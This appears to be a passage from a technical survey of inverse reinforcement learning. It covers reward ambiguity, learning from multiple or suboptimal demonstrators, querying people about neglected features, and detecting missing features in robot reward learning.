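A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more about her reward, because she takes her second choice more often than her third. The same is true under maximum causal entropy, the model from the previous section that averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. For both models, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution applies when the reward depends on the outcome of an action. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal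 probability, the learner can't distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 5 and −3, because both average 1. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

These results treat the rationality coefficient β as known. If it isn't, the learner also can't tell how large the rewards are overall.

Cao and colleagues give an explicit formula for maximum causal entropy, using rewards f(s, a) that already average over outcomes. With λ = 1/β, the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly

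f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v turns out to be the value function for that reward. In a grid of 400 squares with 5 actions, there are 2,000 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each square must sum to 1, so the policy provides only 1,600 independent numbers. The other 400 are the values of v, and no amount of data from this grid will determine them.

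Suppose a demonstrator turns left, towards the wide side, on 80% of trips. Setting v to zero gives a reward of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for turning left and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for turning right, so she prefers the left turn itself by 1.39. A different choice of v predicts the same 80% but moves the whole preference to the next step, where passing on the wide side is worth 1.54 more than passing on the close side (1.39 adjusted for the discount).

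### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity may be harmless if the learner will act in the same environment where it watched the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator rank every policy in the same order, so the learner can pick any of them and plan as well as if it knew the true reward. The rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator agree on the best policies but usually not on how the others rank. The learner might therefore choose a poor substitute if the best policy becomes unavailable, for example because a robot's joint fails.

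The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose the learner has inferred the reward with a bonus of 4.5 for approaching the laptop and a penalty of 5 for leaving it, and then plans with γ = 0.5. The close route is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 and the wide route 0.5, so the learner takes the coffee past the keyboard. A small change in γ can also switch the route if the potential is large enough. With a potential of 100, the bonus for approaching is 90 and the penalty for leaving is 100. At γ = 0.89, the close route is worth 1 and the wide route 0.89.

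Changes in the transition probabilities are also dangerous. If the arm never hits the laptop while taking the wide route, the demonstrations are compatible with a reward of 1,000 for hitting it on that route. If worn motors later create a 1% chance of a collision, a learner that inferred this reward will count the risk as a benefit worth 10.

Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are possible after any change in transition probabilities, however small, and after any change in the discount factor in a problem where actions make a difference. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. For any behaviour the learner observes, there are pairs of rewards that fit it but whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

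This is a worst case that relies on very strange rewards. A learner limited to rewards of the form weight times clearance can't represent a bonus for approaching or hitting the laptop, so it won't make these mistakes. However, that protection comes from the choice of features rather than from the demonstrations, so poorly chosen features would weaken it.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

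A second environment can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior in the first. Let t be how much the demonstrator likes turning left and c how much she likes passing on the wide side, measured so that her log-odds of turning left are t + c. At the first table, this sum is 1.39, but many different values of t and c add up to that. If the laptop is moved so that turning left leads to the close side, the log-odds become t − c. If she still turns left on 80% of trips, she likes turning left, and if she now turns right on 80% of trips, she cares about the laptop.

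Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum causal entropy, in which two people share a reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each person's policy gives a formula for the same f, one with an unknown v and the other with an unknown ṽ. Setting the formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action, or 2,000 equations in 800 unknowns for the 400-square grid. If the environments are different enough, the equations either determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour, or have no solution. If they have no solution, the two people can't share a reward. For optimal demonstrators, Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who need several well-chosen environments and recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant.

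With limited data, whether two environments are "different enough" is a matter of degree. After 100 trips, the standard error on the log-odds at the first table is 0.25. Another 100 trips with the laptop moved give an estimate of c with a standard error of about 0.18. Suppose instead that the second table differs from the first only in that the arm ends up on the unintended side 1% of the time. The log-odds there are t + 0.98c, so the learner has to estimate c from a difference of 0.02c, and the standard error of that estimate is about 18. The two environments still determine the reward in principle, but in practice they are useless for estimating c.

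A deadline can sometimes provide the same information about the reward as a second environment. On the last step, the demonstrator's choice depends only on immediate rewards and on any known reward for where she finishes. Her earlier choices also depend on future rewards. If the reward stays the same throughout, comparing her earlier and last choices separates the immediate rewards from the influence of future ones. For example, Cao and colleagues show that if actions have deterministic outcomes, the demonstrator can stay put at the start, and she can reach every state within d steps, then watching her behaviour over d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant.

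If the reward itself can change over time, the ambiguity returns at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) suggest choosing the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end and keeps each reward for as long as it can explain the policy, which they prove gives the fewest switches. They also consider looking for the reward that needs the fewest features. Both rules are reasonable for someone with stable goals, but the demonstrations can't confirm that the demonstrator's goals are stable.

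Collecting a demonstration often takes far more effort than rearranging a table, so it makes sense for the learner to choose where to ask for the next one. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses by tracking how much information it has about each combination of weights. At the first table, 100 trips provide 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 units of information about t + c (the standard error of 0.25 is one over the square root of 16) and none about t − c. The learner should ask for the next demonstration at the table with the laptop moved, which would provide information about t − c.

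In general, the algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has. Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's loss in the worst of the available environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In other environments, some error may remain however many rounds the algorithm runs. They report that their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

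The proof assumes that the learner knows the relevant features and the demonstrator's β, and that the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model. If she does worse than the model predicts, the guarantee has an extra error term proportional to her shortfall.

### An optimal expert with weaker colleagues

Extra demonstrators can also shrink the feasible set within a single environment, even if they perform worse than the first. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, where they add suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one.

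Consider a problem with one state and three actions, a, b and c, whose rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. An optimal expert always chooses a, so the learner knows that a is at least as good as b and c, but (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) are both possible. A second person always chooses b, and the learner knows that her reward is at most 0.2 below the best possible. This rules out (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), where b earns 0.7 less than a. Measured by area, the bound removes 78% of the rewards consistent with the expert's choices. The learner also now knows that b is a safe substitute if a becomes unavailable, which the expert's choices could not show.

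### When nobody is optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the expert altogether. For each demonstrator k, their learner needs two things:

- The occupancy d_k(s, a) is the share of her discounted time that she spends in state s taking action a. These shares sum to 1, so r·d_k is her average reward per step.
- The bound ε_k is a number that somebody declares in advance. It means that she earns at most ε_k less than the best possible average under the true reward.

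A reward r is feasible if the best possible average exceeds r·d_k by no more than ε_k, for every demonstrator. Kim and colleagues turn this into linear constraints by adding an unknown V(s) for each state:

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action,

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator,

where μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. The first line forces V to be at least the optimal value, and the smallest V that satisfies it is exactly the optimal value. The second line then limits each demonstrator's shortfall. Because everything is linear in r and V, a standard linear programming solver can search the set. The rewards must again be non-negative and sum to 1, since otherwise the learner could satisfy any bound by making all the rewards tiny.

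The joint feasible set is the intersection of the individual sets. In the three-action example, if one demonstrator always chooses a and another always chooses b, each with a declared bound of 0.2, then the rewards (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) are both feasible. Under the second, each demonstrator loses only 0.1. The best action may therefore be c, which neither demonstrator chose, as it is in about 15% of the feasible set by area.

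Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, as long as the other demonstrators' bounds stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than the largest loss that any remaining reward assigns to that demonstrator. For example, someone who always chooses c would lose 0.6 under the reward (0.6, 0.4, 0). This is the largest possible loss here, so any declared bound below 0.6 would rule out at least one reward.

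Kim and colleagues then ask how close the joint set is to the set they would have got from a perfect demonstrator with occupancy d*. They measure the gap as the most that perfect behaviour could lose under any reward in the joint set. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the declared bounds are correct.

The first theorem covers demonstrators who are nearly optimal. If some mixture of them has occupancy d and average bound ε, the gap is at most ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε, where ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. The ε term arises because average reward is linear in occupancy, so the mixture loses at most ε under any feasible reward. The other term arises because no single reward exceeds 1, so moving from d to d* changes the average reward by at most ‖d − d*‖₁. In the three-action example, if a is the best action, the gap is at most 0.2.

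The second theorem doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which perfect behaviour loses more than δ. Suppose there is a reward r′ that does make perfect behaviour optimal, and a demonstrator k whose loss under r′ is within δ of her declared bound. Suppose also that perfect behaviour beats her by more under r̃ than under r′. Her loss under r̃ is the sum of three parts:

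loss of d* under r̃ + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + loss of k under r′.

The first part is more than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least ε_k − δ. Their sum exceeds ε_k, so r̃ violates her bound and is ruled out. If such a demonstrator exists for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to achieve this for any δ above zero.

Kim and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient coverage, but demonstrations can include every right choice and still not meet it. Suppose the arm makes two kinds of trip equally often, each with a right route and a wrong one, and the true reward is 0.5 for each right route. One demonstrator gets only the first kind of trip right, and the other gets only the second kind right. Each loses 0.25, and we declare exactly that loss. Although the two have shown every right choice between them, another reward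 is still feasible, in which the wrong route on the first kind of trip is worth 0.5, the right one is worth nothing, and both routes on the second kind are worth 0.25. Under that reward, the first demonstrator loses 0.25, as allowed, and the second loses nothing. Nobody can check the condition in advance either, because it refers to perfect behaviour, which nobody has observed.

### Where a single best fit goes wrong

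A method that fits one reward to all the data can let many poor demonstrators outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues show this for maximum entropy with two actions, where the first is truly better. One demonstrator chooses the first action 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01. The others always choose the second, and their bound of 1 means we know nothing about their skill. Suppose the learner uses β = 5 for the good demonstrator and β = 0.5 for each of the bad ones. With ten bad demonstrators, the best fit favours the second action, and with 22 the margin is at least 0.5. In the feasible set, the good demonstrator's bound limits any advantage for the second action to about 0.01, however many others disagree.

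The failure occurs only if the learner assigns the bad demonstrators a positive β. With β = 0 the learner would ignore them, which is arguably what a bound of 1 should mean. But a method that estimates β from the data could well do worse, because people who always make the same choice look very reliable.

Kim and colleagues construct a similar failure for methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations. Their learner is given only the information that three demonstrations are better than a fourth. Two of the three mostly use the second-best action and one uses the best. All the comparisons are true, but the best fit gives the whole reward to the second-best action because it appears in more of the better demonstrations. This test is less fair to the ranking method, since only the feasible-set method uses the information that one of the demonstrators is perfect.

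### Choosing one reward from the set

A uniform reward, which is the same for every action in every state, satisfies all of these constraints because it makes no action better than another. So the feasible set is never empty, even when demonstrators conflict. Suppose three people always choose a, b and c respectively, and we treat all three choices as optimal. The only feasible reward is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The learner infers that the choice doesn't matter, although each person may care about it a great deal.

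Even when the demonstrations don't conflict, the uniform reward is feasible, and a solver may return it. Kim and colleagues' main remedy is to compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that the engineer knows or assumes to be much worse. The learner picks the feasible reward under which the demonstrators outperform the baseline by the largest average margin. A uniform reward gives a margin of zero, so the learner chooses it only if no other feasible reward gives a positive margin.

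They also suggest requiring every untaken action to look worse than the best action by some margin. In the three-action example, a margin above 0.2 rules out c as the best action. But this assumes that people avoid c because it is bad, when they may never have thought of it.

Another option is to take the centre of the set. Kim and colleagues cite Lazzati and Metelli (2025), who use an explicit formula to compute a centroid, the average of the rewards in a region, as a representative reward. For the demonstrators who choose a and b, the centroid of the feasible set is about (0.39, 0.39, 0.22), so the learner would choose a or b. As with the average over a Bayesian posterior, planning for the centroid is best in expectation if all the feasible rewards are equally likely. They may not be, and the true reward may lie in the 15% of the set where c is best.

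### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method in a simulated 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Demonstrators took the best ordinary route wherever they didn't know about a portal. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew all 20 and acted perfectly. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The researchers set every bound to 0.1 and every β to 1, and measured how much perfect behaviour would lose under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

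| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because no demonstrator in that series knew more than one portal. Maximum entropy hardly improved, since for any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored it, and the method treated this as evidence about what they wanted. The feasible-set method combined what each demonstrator knew. But its results are for a single reward, which it picked using a baseline policy, so they don't show that the whole feasible set was small. The baseline also gave it information that maximum entropy didn't have.

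The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions that needed between one and five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. After training, the model scored pairs of answers, one correct and one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, the correct answer scored higher 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

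Part of this advantage probably comes from the baseline again. Every tool name in the baseline answers was "unknown", so the feasible-set method learned directly that "unknown" was bad. Most of the demonstrations also contained the word, and nothing in the data given to maximum entropy marked it as a mistake.

### What if the declared bounds are wrong?

The results of this method depend heavily on the bounds. Loose bounds rule out very little, and a bound of 1 rules out nothing, while bounds that are too tight can exclude the true rewards. Suppose the true rewards for a, b and c are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and we declare as before that the people who choose a and b are each within 0.2 of the best. The person who chooses b actually loses 0.6, but every reward left in the set puts her loss at 0.2 or less. The learner therefore rules out the true rewards, and more demonstrations from the same two people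 won't correct the error.

The bounds are also hard to set. Whether a loss of 0.2 is large or small depends on the scale of the rewards, which the learner is still trying to infer. With three actions the average reward is a third, but with the grid's 2,000 combinations of square and action it is 0.0005. To set a bound, an engineer who knows that an operator gets one trip in ten wrong also needs to know how bad the wrong trips are.

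Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not be available. They suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them, while checking the learner's performance on separate validation data and how badly it has to violate the constraints. The choice of bounds has to depend mainly on the validation data, because the uniform reward satisfies even the tightest bounds, so tightening them never produces an outright contradiction.

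Direct comparisons between demonstrators can produce a contradiction. If we also know that the person who chooses a does better than the person who chooses b by at least 0.1, the uniform reward is no longer feasible, and the set of feasible rewards can become empty. If it does, at least one of the declared numbers must be wrong, but the learner can't tell which.

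## What does variation in a feature say about its weight?

A demonstrator may be more careful about one feature than another. Suppose she keeps the coffee cup upright on every trip but passes the laptop at a different distance each time. Most methods would give distance from the laptop a weight near zero, so the robot could later carry the cup right past the laptop.

Suppose that clearance runs from 0 to 1 and that the possible trajectories cover this range evenly. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a clearance weight of 10 predicts an average clearance of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight of zero predicts an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Maximum entropy picks the weight whose predicted average matches the demonstrated average, so if the demonstrated clearances scatter across the whole range and average about 0.5, the inferred weight is near zero. Occasional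 inattention lowers the inferred weight less. If someone with a true weight of 10 watches the laptop on half her trips and ignores it on the rest, her clearance averages 0.7, and the learner infers a weight of about 2.7.

The method responds here to the average, not the spread. It would also assign a weight of zero to someone who passes the laptop at exactly 0.5 every time because she thinks that is far enough. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by adding the squares and products of the state variables as features. A learner that matches these features matches the variances in the demonstrations as well as the averages. For example, with weights of 50 on clearance and −50 on its square, the reward peaks at 0.5 and the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, which fits the steady demonstrator but not the scattered one. However, the number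 of features grows quickly, and a state with 27 measurements would need 405.

### Why might the distance vary?

Measuring the spread doesn't identify its cause. The demonstrator may be indifferent to the laptop, in which case a weight near zero is correct. She may care about it but have been concentrating on the cup. She may have been watching the laptop but found it hard to control the distance. Or her demonstrations may never have tested the feature. If the laptop always stood at the far edge of the table, every route was safe, and the distance varied only because the destination did. Unless she is indifferent, the robot should keep away from the laptop.

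Merker and colleagues represent these possibilities by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient. The probability of a trajectory is then

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(ξ)),

where fᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i along trajectory ξ, and βᵢ says how consistently the demonstrations reflect that feature. If all the coefficients are equal, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model.

Each βᵢ appears only multiplied by its own weight, so the demonstrations determine only the product, as they do with a single β. A single β preserves the trade-offs between features, but a separate coefficient for each feature makes them ambiguous, so the learner can't tell how far the demonstrator would let the cup lean to stay clear of the laptop.

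If βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula. Every weight, positive or negative, then gives the demonstrations the same probability, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help identify the weight. A small coefficient is nearly as bad, even if the learner knows its value. If her choices in the two-route example are close to fifty-fifty, the standard error on the product βᵢwᵢ after 100 trips is 0.2. With a βᵢ of 0.1, the standard error on the weight is 2.

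### Finding the feature and asking about it

Because the demonstrations can't settle the matter, Merker and colleagues have the learner ask. Their algorithm, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), works as follows:

1. Ask a language model which of the candidate features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drop the others.
2. Calculate how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
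3. Compare this variance with two reference distributions, one from simulated demonstrators who optimise the feature and one from simulated demonstrators who ignore it.
4. Calculate the probability of every possible set of neglected features, and choose the most probable set.
5. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and ask for demonstrations that focus on them.
6. Fit one set of weights to the old and new demonstrations together, using different coefficients for each.

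A variance is hard to interpret without the reference distributions because some features may naturally vary far more than others, as clearance may compared with the angle of the cup. To build these distributions, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators for every combination of optimised and ignored features, repeatedly drew samples of ten demonstrations, and recorded how much each feature varied.

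Suppose the observed variance in clearance is ten times as likely if the demonstrator ignored the laptop as if she optimised clearance, and the variance in uprightness is ten times as likely if she optimised uprightness as if she ignored it. The algorithm treats the features as independent, so it multiplies these ratios. If all the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability that she neglected only the laptop is now 83%. Real features often depend on each other, as Merker and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a route that swings wide of the laptop may bring the cup closer to the human, in which case the variances in those two distances are not separate pieces of evidence.

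Low variance can also mislead the algorithm. If the laptop is always in the same remote corner, clearance may be high and steady on every trip even though the demonstrator never thinks about it. The algorithm would probably classify the feature as well taught and generate no question about it. The language model can cause a similar omission because it predicts what a typical person would want, so someone with an unusual concern about the bowl on the table would never get a question about it.

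Asking helps because it changes what the person attends to. If she cares about the distance to the laptop, it should vary less in her new demonstrations. If it stays scattered even when she is thinking about it, the learner can reasonably infer that she is indifferent and that the weight is low.

The different coefficients in the last step matter because someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup lean. A learner that pooled all the demonstrations would take this as evidence that the person doesn't care much about the cup. For the original demonstrations, ASQ uses a low coefficient for the laptop and a high one for the cup, and for the new ones it does the reverse. It therefore learns about the cup mainly from the original set and about the laptop mainly from the new one.

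That leaves few demonstrations in which the person balances the two. The relative size of the weights therefore depends heavily on the assumption that she is as reliable about the laptop when asked to focus on it as she was about the cup without prompting. If she is twice as reliable, the learner will give the laptop about twice the weight it should have. The method also assumes that the problem was attention. If she can't hold the arm at a steady distance, she will fail again when asked, and this time the learner will treat the failure as deliberate.

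### Does asking help?

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with four features that mattered. Simulated demonstrators gave 10 initial demonstrations that ignored one or two of the features, then up to five more that targeted the features the learner asked about. The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

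When the demonstrators had ignored one feature, ASQ did better than asking about features at random, and it came close to a learner that already knew which feature to ask about. With two ignored features it still had an advantage, though the size varied from pair to pair. It also handled four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, because the language model removed them from the list. Unusually, demonstrators who ignored height above the table still did well, because optimising the other three features happened to produce good trajectories. The simulated demonstrators followed the same formula that the learner used, so these results show that the procedure works when people behave as the model assumes.

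In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed the route it would currently take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person tried all three conditions. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test trajectories.

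| Condition | Mean change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Named feature | +0.021 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's route | −0.016 |

The differences between the named-feature condition and the other two are statistically significant but small, at about 4% of the range. They also depend on the separate coefficients the learner applied only in the named-feature condition, the only one where it had information about what people had been asked to attend to. Without those coefficients, the named-feature demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers applied separate coefficients in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the explanations seem to have helped mainly by improving how the learner interpreted the demonstrations, and there is little evidence that they made the demonstrations themselves more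 informative.

People did follow the instruction, though. They reported concentrating on the named feature, and their results varied more on the other features. But after watching the robot's route, they often misidentified the feature it had trouble with.

The wording of the request was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people thought they should show a safe working distance, and others thought they should stay as far away as possible. In the laptop task, the standard deviation between participants' average clearances rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 when the robot named the feature. If the learner had pooled demonstrations from several people, this spread could have looked like inattention, even though everyone was paying attention.

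The study leaves two important parts of the method untested. The explanation always named the right feature, so the results don't show whether ASQ can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The researchers also told participants beforehand to keep away from the laptop and people, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which would identify indifference more directly and often save the person from demonstrating anything.

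### Comparing routes instead of demonstrating them

If a person found a feature hard to demonstrate, asking her to try again may not be the best solution. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up to the work on ASQ, Merker and colleagues propose showing her two trajectories and asking which she prefers. She can recognise a safe distance even if she can't keep the arm at that distance herself.

The learner starts with a normal approximation to its posterior over the weights from the original demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Without the discarding, the learner would infer from the original demonstrations that the laptop doesn't matter, and would have to use its first few questions to overturn that conclusion.

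It then chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison it expects to be most informative about the weights. Because it is now most uncertain about the laptop, it tends to pick trajectories that differ in clearance. It can also tell the person to focus on clearance, and it then assumes her answer depends only on that.

In simulation, this method earned 13.0% more reward than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. However, if the learner wrongly infers that the demonstrator neglected a feature, it discards good evidence and starts out worse.

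Telling people what to focus on also had a drawback. When only one feature was neglected, performance rose over the first few questions and then fell. Answers about the laptop alone can show that the person wants to avoid it, but not how much she would tilt the cup to do so. As the laptop feature's weight grew, the other weights shrank, because the method limits the length of the weight vector. It might be better to focus on the neglected feature at first and ask about trade-offs later, which Merker and colleagues leave to future work.

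They also ran a study in which 12 people answered ten questions in each of two tasks. Correcting the learner's starting beliefs significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling people what to focus on, and doing both worked best. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features. The original demonstrations came from a simulation, so the participants were not correcting their own demonstrations.

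Answering questions was physically much easier than guiding the arm. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for people who gave demonstrations after an explanation in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but with 12 people in each group this difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants liked having one thing to focus on, but others disliked it, including one who was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

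### When the feature isn't on the list

ASQ can ask only about features it already has. As Arora and Doshi note, the accuracy of inverse reinforcement learning depends on having features that cover everything the expert cares about. Suppose the demonstrator steers around a potted plant that the learner has no feature for. Her distance from the laptop will vary with the plant's position, and ASQ may ask her about the laptop even though it did not affect her path.

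When a robot lacks a feature, it can also learn the wrong weight for one it has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns that she wants it to stay low.

One warning sign is that none of the available weights explain her behaviour well. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) detect this by estimating a single β together with the weights. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 so that β has a definite scale. β will be high for any combination of the listed features that explains the demonstration, so if it is low for every combination, the learner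 should suspect that something is missing.

They illustrated this with a robot that had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop:

- After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table, the robot put most of its belief on the right weights and the highest available β.
- After a real person's imperfect demonstration of the same goal, it still favoured the right weights, but with a lower β and less certainty.
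- After a perfect demonstration of staying away from the human, which was not on its list, it spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration. It ignores the demonstration automatically if it assigns all probability to β = 0, because the demonstration is then equally likely under every set of weights and the probabilities of the weights don't change.

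A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a careless demonstrator also produces one. It would help to check whether the unexplained part of her behaviour is consistent. If she makes the same detour every time, a missing feature or a habit is more likely than random error. The robot can also make the opposite mistake. Bobu and colleagues point out that the listed features may explain a demonstration fairly well by coincidence, and the robot will then mistake the missing feature for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list of features grows, and only more varied demonstrations can expose it.

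For physical corrections, the 2018 paper has a faster test. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. It then estimates

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, and k is the number of independent directions of force, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the actual push has a size of 5. If the smallest equivalent push has a size of 4.9, the person pushed almost as efficiently as possible, and β̂ is about 3.5. If a push of size 1 would have been enough, most of her effort went into something the listed features don't measure, and β̂ is about 0.15. The robot uses this estimate to judge how likely it is that she was correcting a listed feature, and updates its weights less when that is unlikely.

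Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected either the height or the angle of a cup. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its behaviour was significantly closer to what people wanted than that of a robot that always learned from corrections. When it had the feature, the two robots did not differ significantly. People also reported less unintended learning. But the robot had only avoided learning the wrong thing and still hadn't learned what they cared about.

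### Teaching the robot a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) goes further and has the person teach the robot the missing feature. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

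She doesn't have to put a number on any position. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along each trace, apart from small errors, and that by default all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value. It trains a neural network φ to predict which of two positions has more of the feature, using

P(s has more than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Every pair of positions in a trace provides one comparison, so a trace with 39 positions provides 741. After training, the robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the earlier correction it couldn't explain to update that weight. The robot therefore learns what closeness to the laptop means from the traces, and how much it matters from the correction.

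Demonstrations have to teach both the features and their weights at once. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who demonstrates a route around a laptop. A robot that learns from raw positions might conclude that she likes curved paths.

In the 2021 experiments, an expert taught one missing feature in each of three tasks. For every amount of data tested, the resulting rewards were more accurate than those of a neural network that learned from demonstrations. The researchers then asked 12 people to teach the same features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. On average, the participants' features were less accurate than the expert's, but not significantly, and they were far more accurate than untrained ones. Rewards built on the participants' features were still more accurate than the network's,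 even though the network had expert demonstrations from the real robot. But an expert also provided the corrections that set the weights, so the test shows only that these people could teach features and leaves open whether they could teach a complete reward.

The 2022 paper extends the method to robots that start with no features. The extended method outperformed learning from demonstrations alone most of the time, but the results were less clear when the features came from novices in the simulator.

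All 12 people in the 2021 study had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. In practice, a person would have to work out for herself which feature the robot was missing and find a movement that shows it. Finding a movement is easy when the feature is distance from a laptop, but Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

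## Can a learner do better than the people who taught it?

Suppose a demonstrator wants to take the wide route past the laptop but misjudges the arm's reach, so she manages it on only 40 trips out of 100. A learner that matches her features will also go wide on 40% of trips. A learner that fits a Boltzmann model and then plans for the highest reward will do even worse. The fitted weight on clearance is ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, so the learner infers that she prefers the close route and takes it every time.

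A learner that treats mistakes as random can outperform someone who usually chooses correctly, like the earlier demonstrator who went wide on 80% of trips. But if the demonstrator usually chooses wrongly, the learner will make the same errors even more often.

Pooling several people's demonstrations doesn't remove the problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove that if several imperfect people give equal numbers of demonstrations, the maximum entropy policy earns exactly their average reward. For example, if three people go wide on 90%, 80% and 40% of trips, the learned policy goes wide on 70%. To do better reliably, the learner needs more information, such as which features are good or which attempts went badly.

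### Knowing which features are good

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also limits how much better than the demonstrator a learner can do. They removed this limit by assuming that an engineer knows the sign of every weight, for example that more clearance is better and more spilling is worse.

If we flip the sign of every bad feature, all the weights are at least zero, and we can scale them to sum to 1. The learner then looks for the mixture of policies ψ that solves

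max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_D),

where μ_D is the demonstrator's feature expectations. The inner minimum is the learner's advantage over her under the least favourable weights. Those weights put everything on the feature where the learner gains least, so the learner is maximising its smallest gain.

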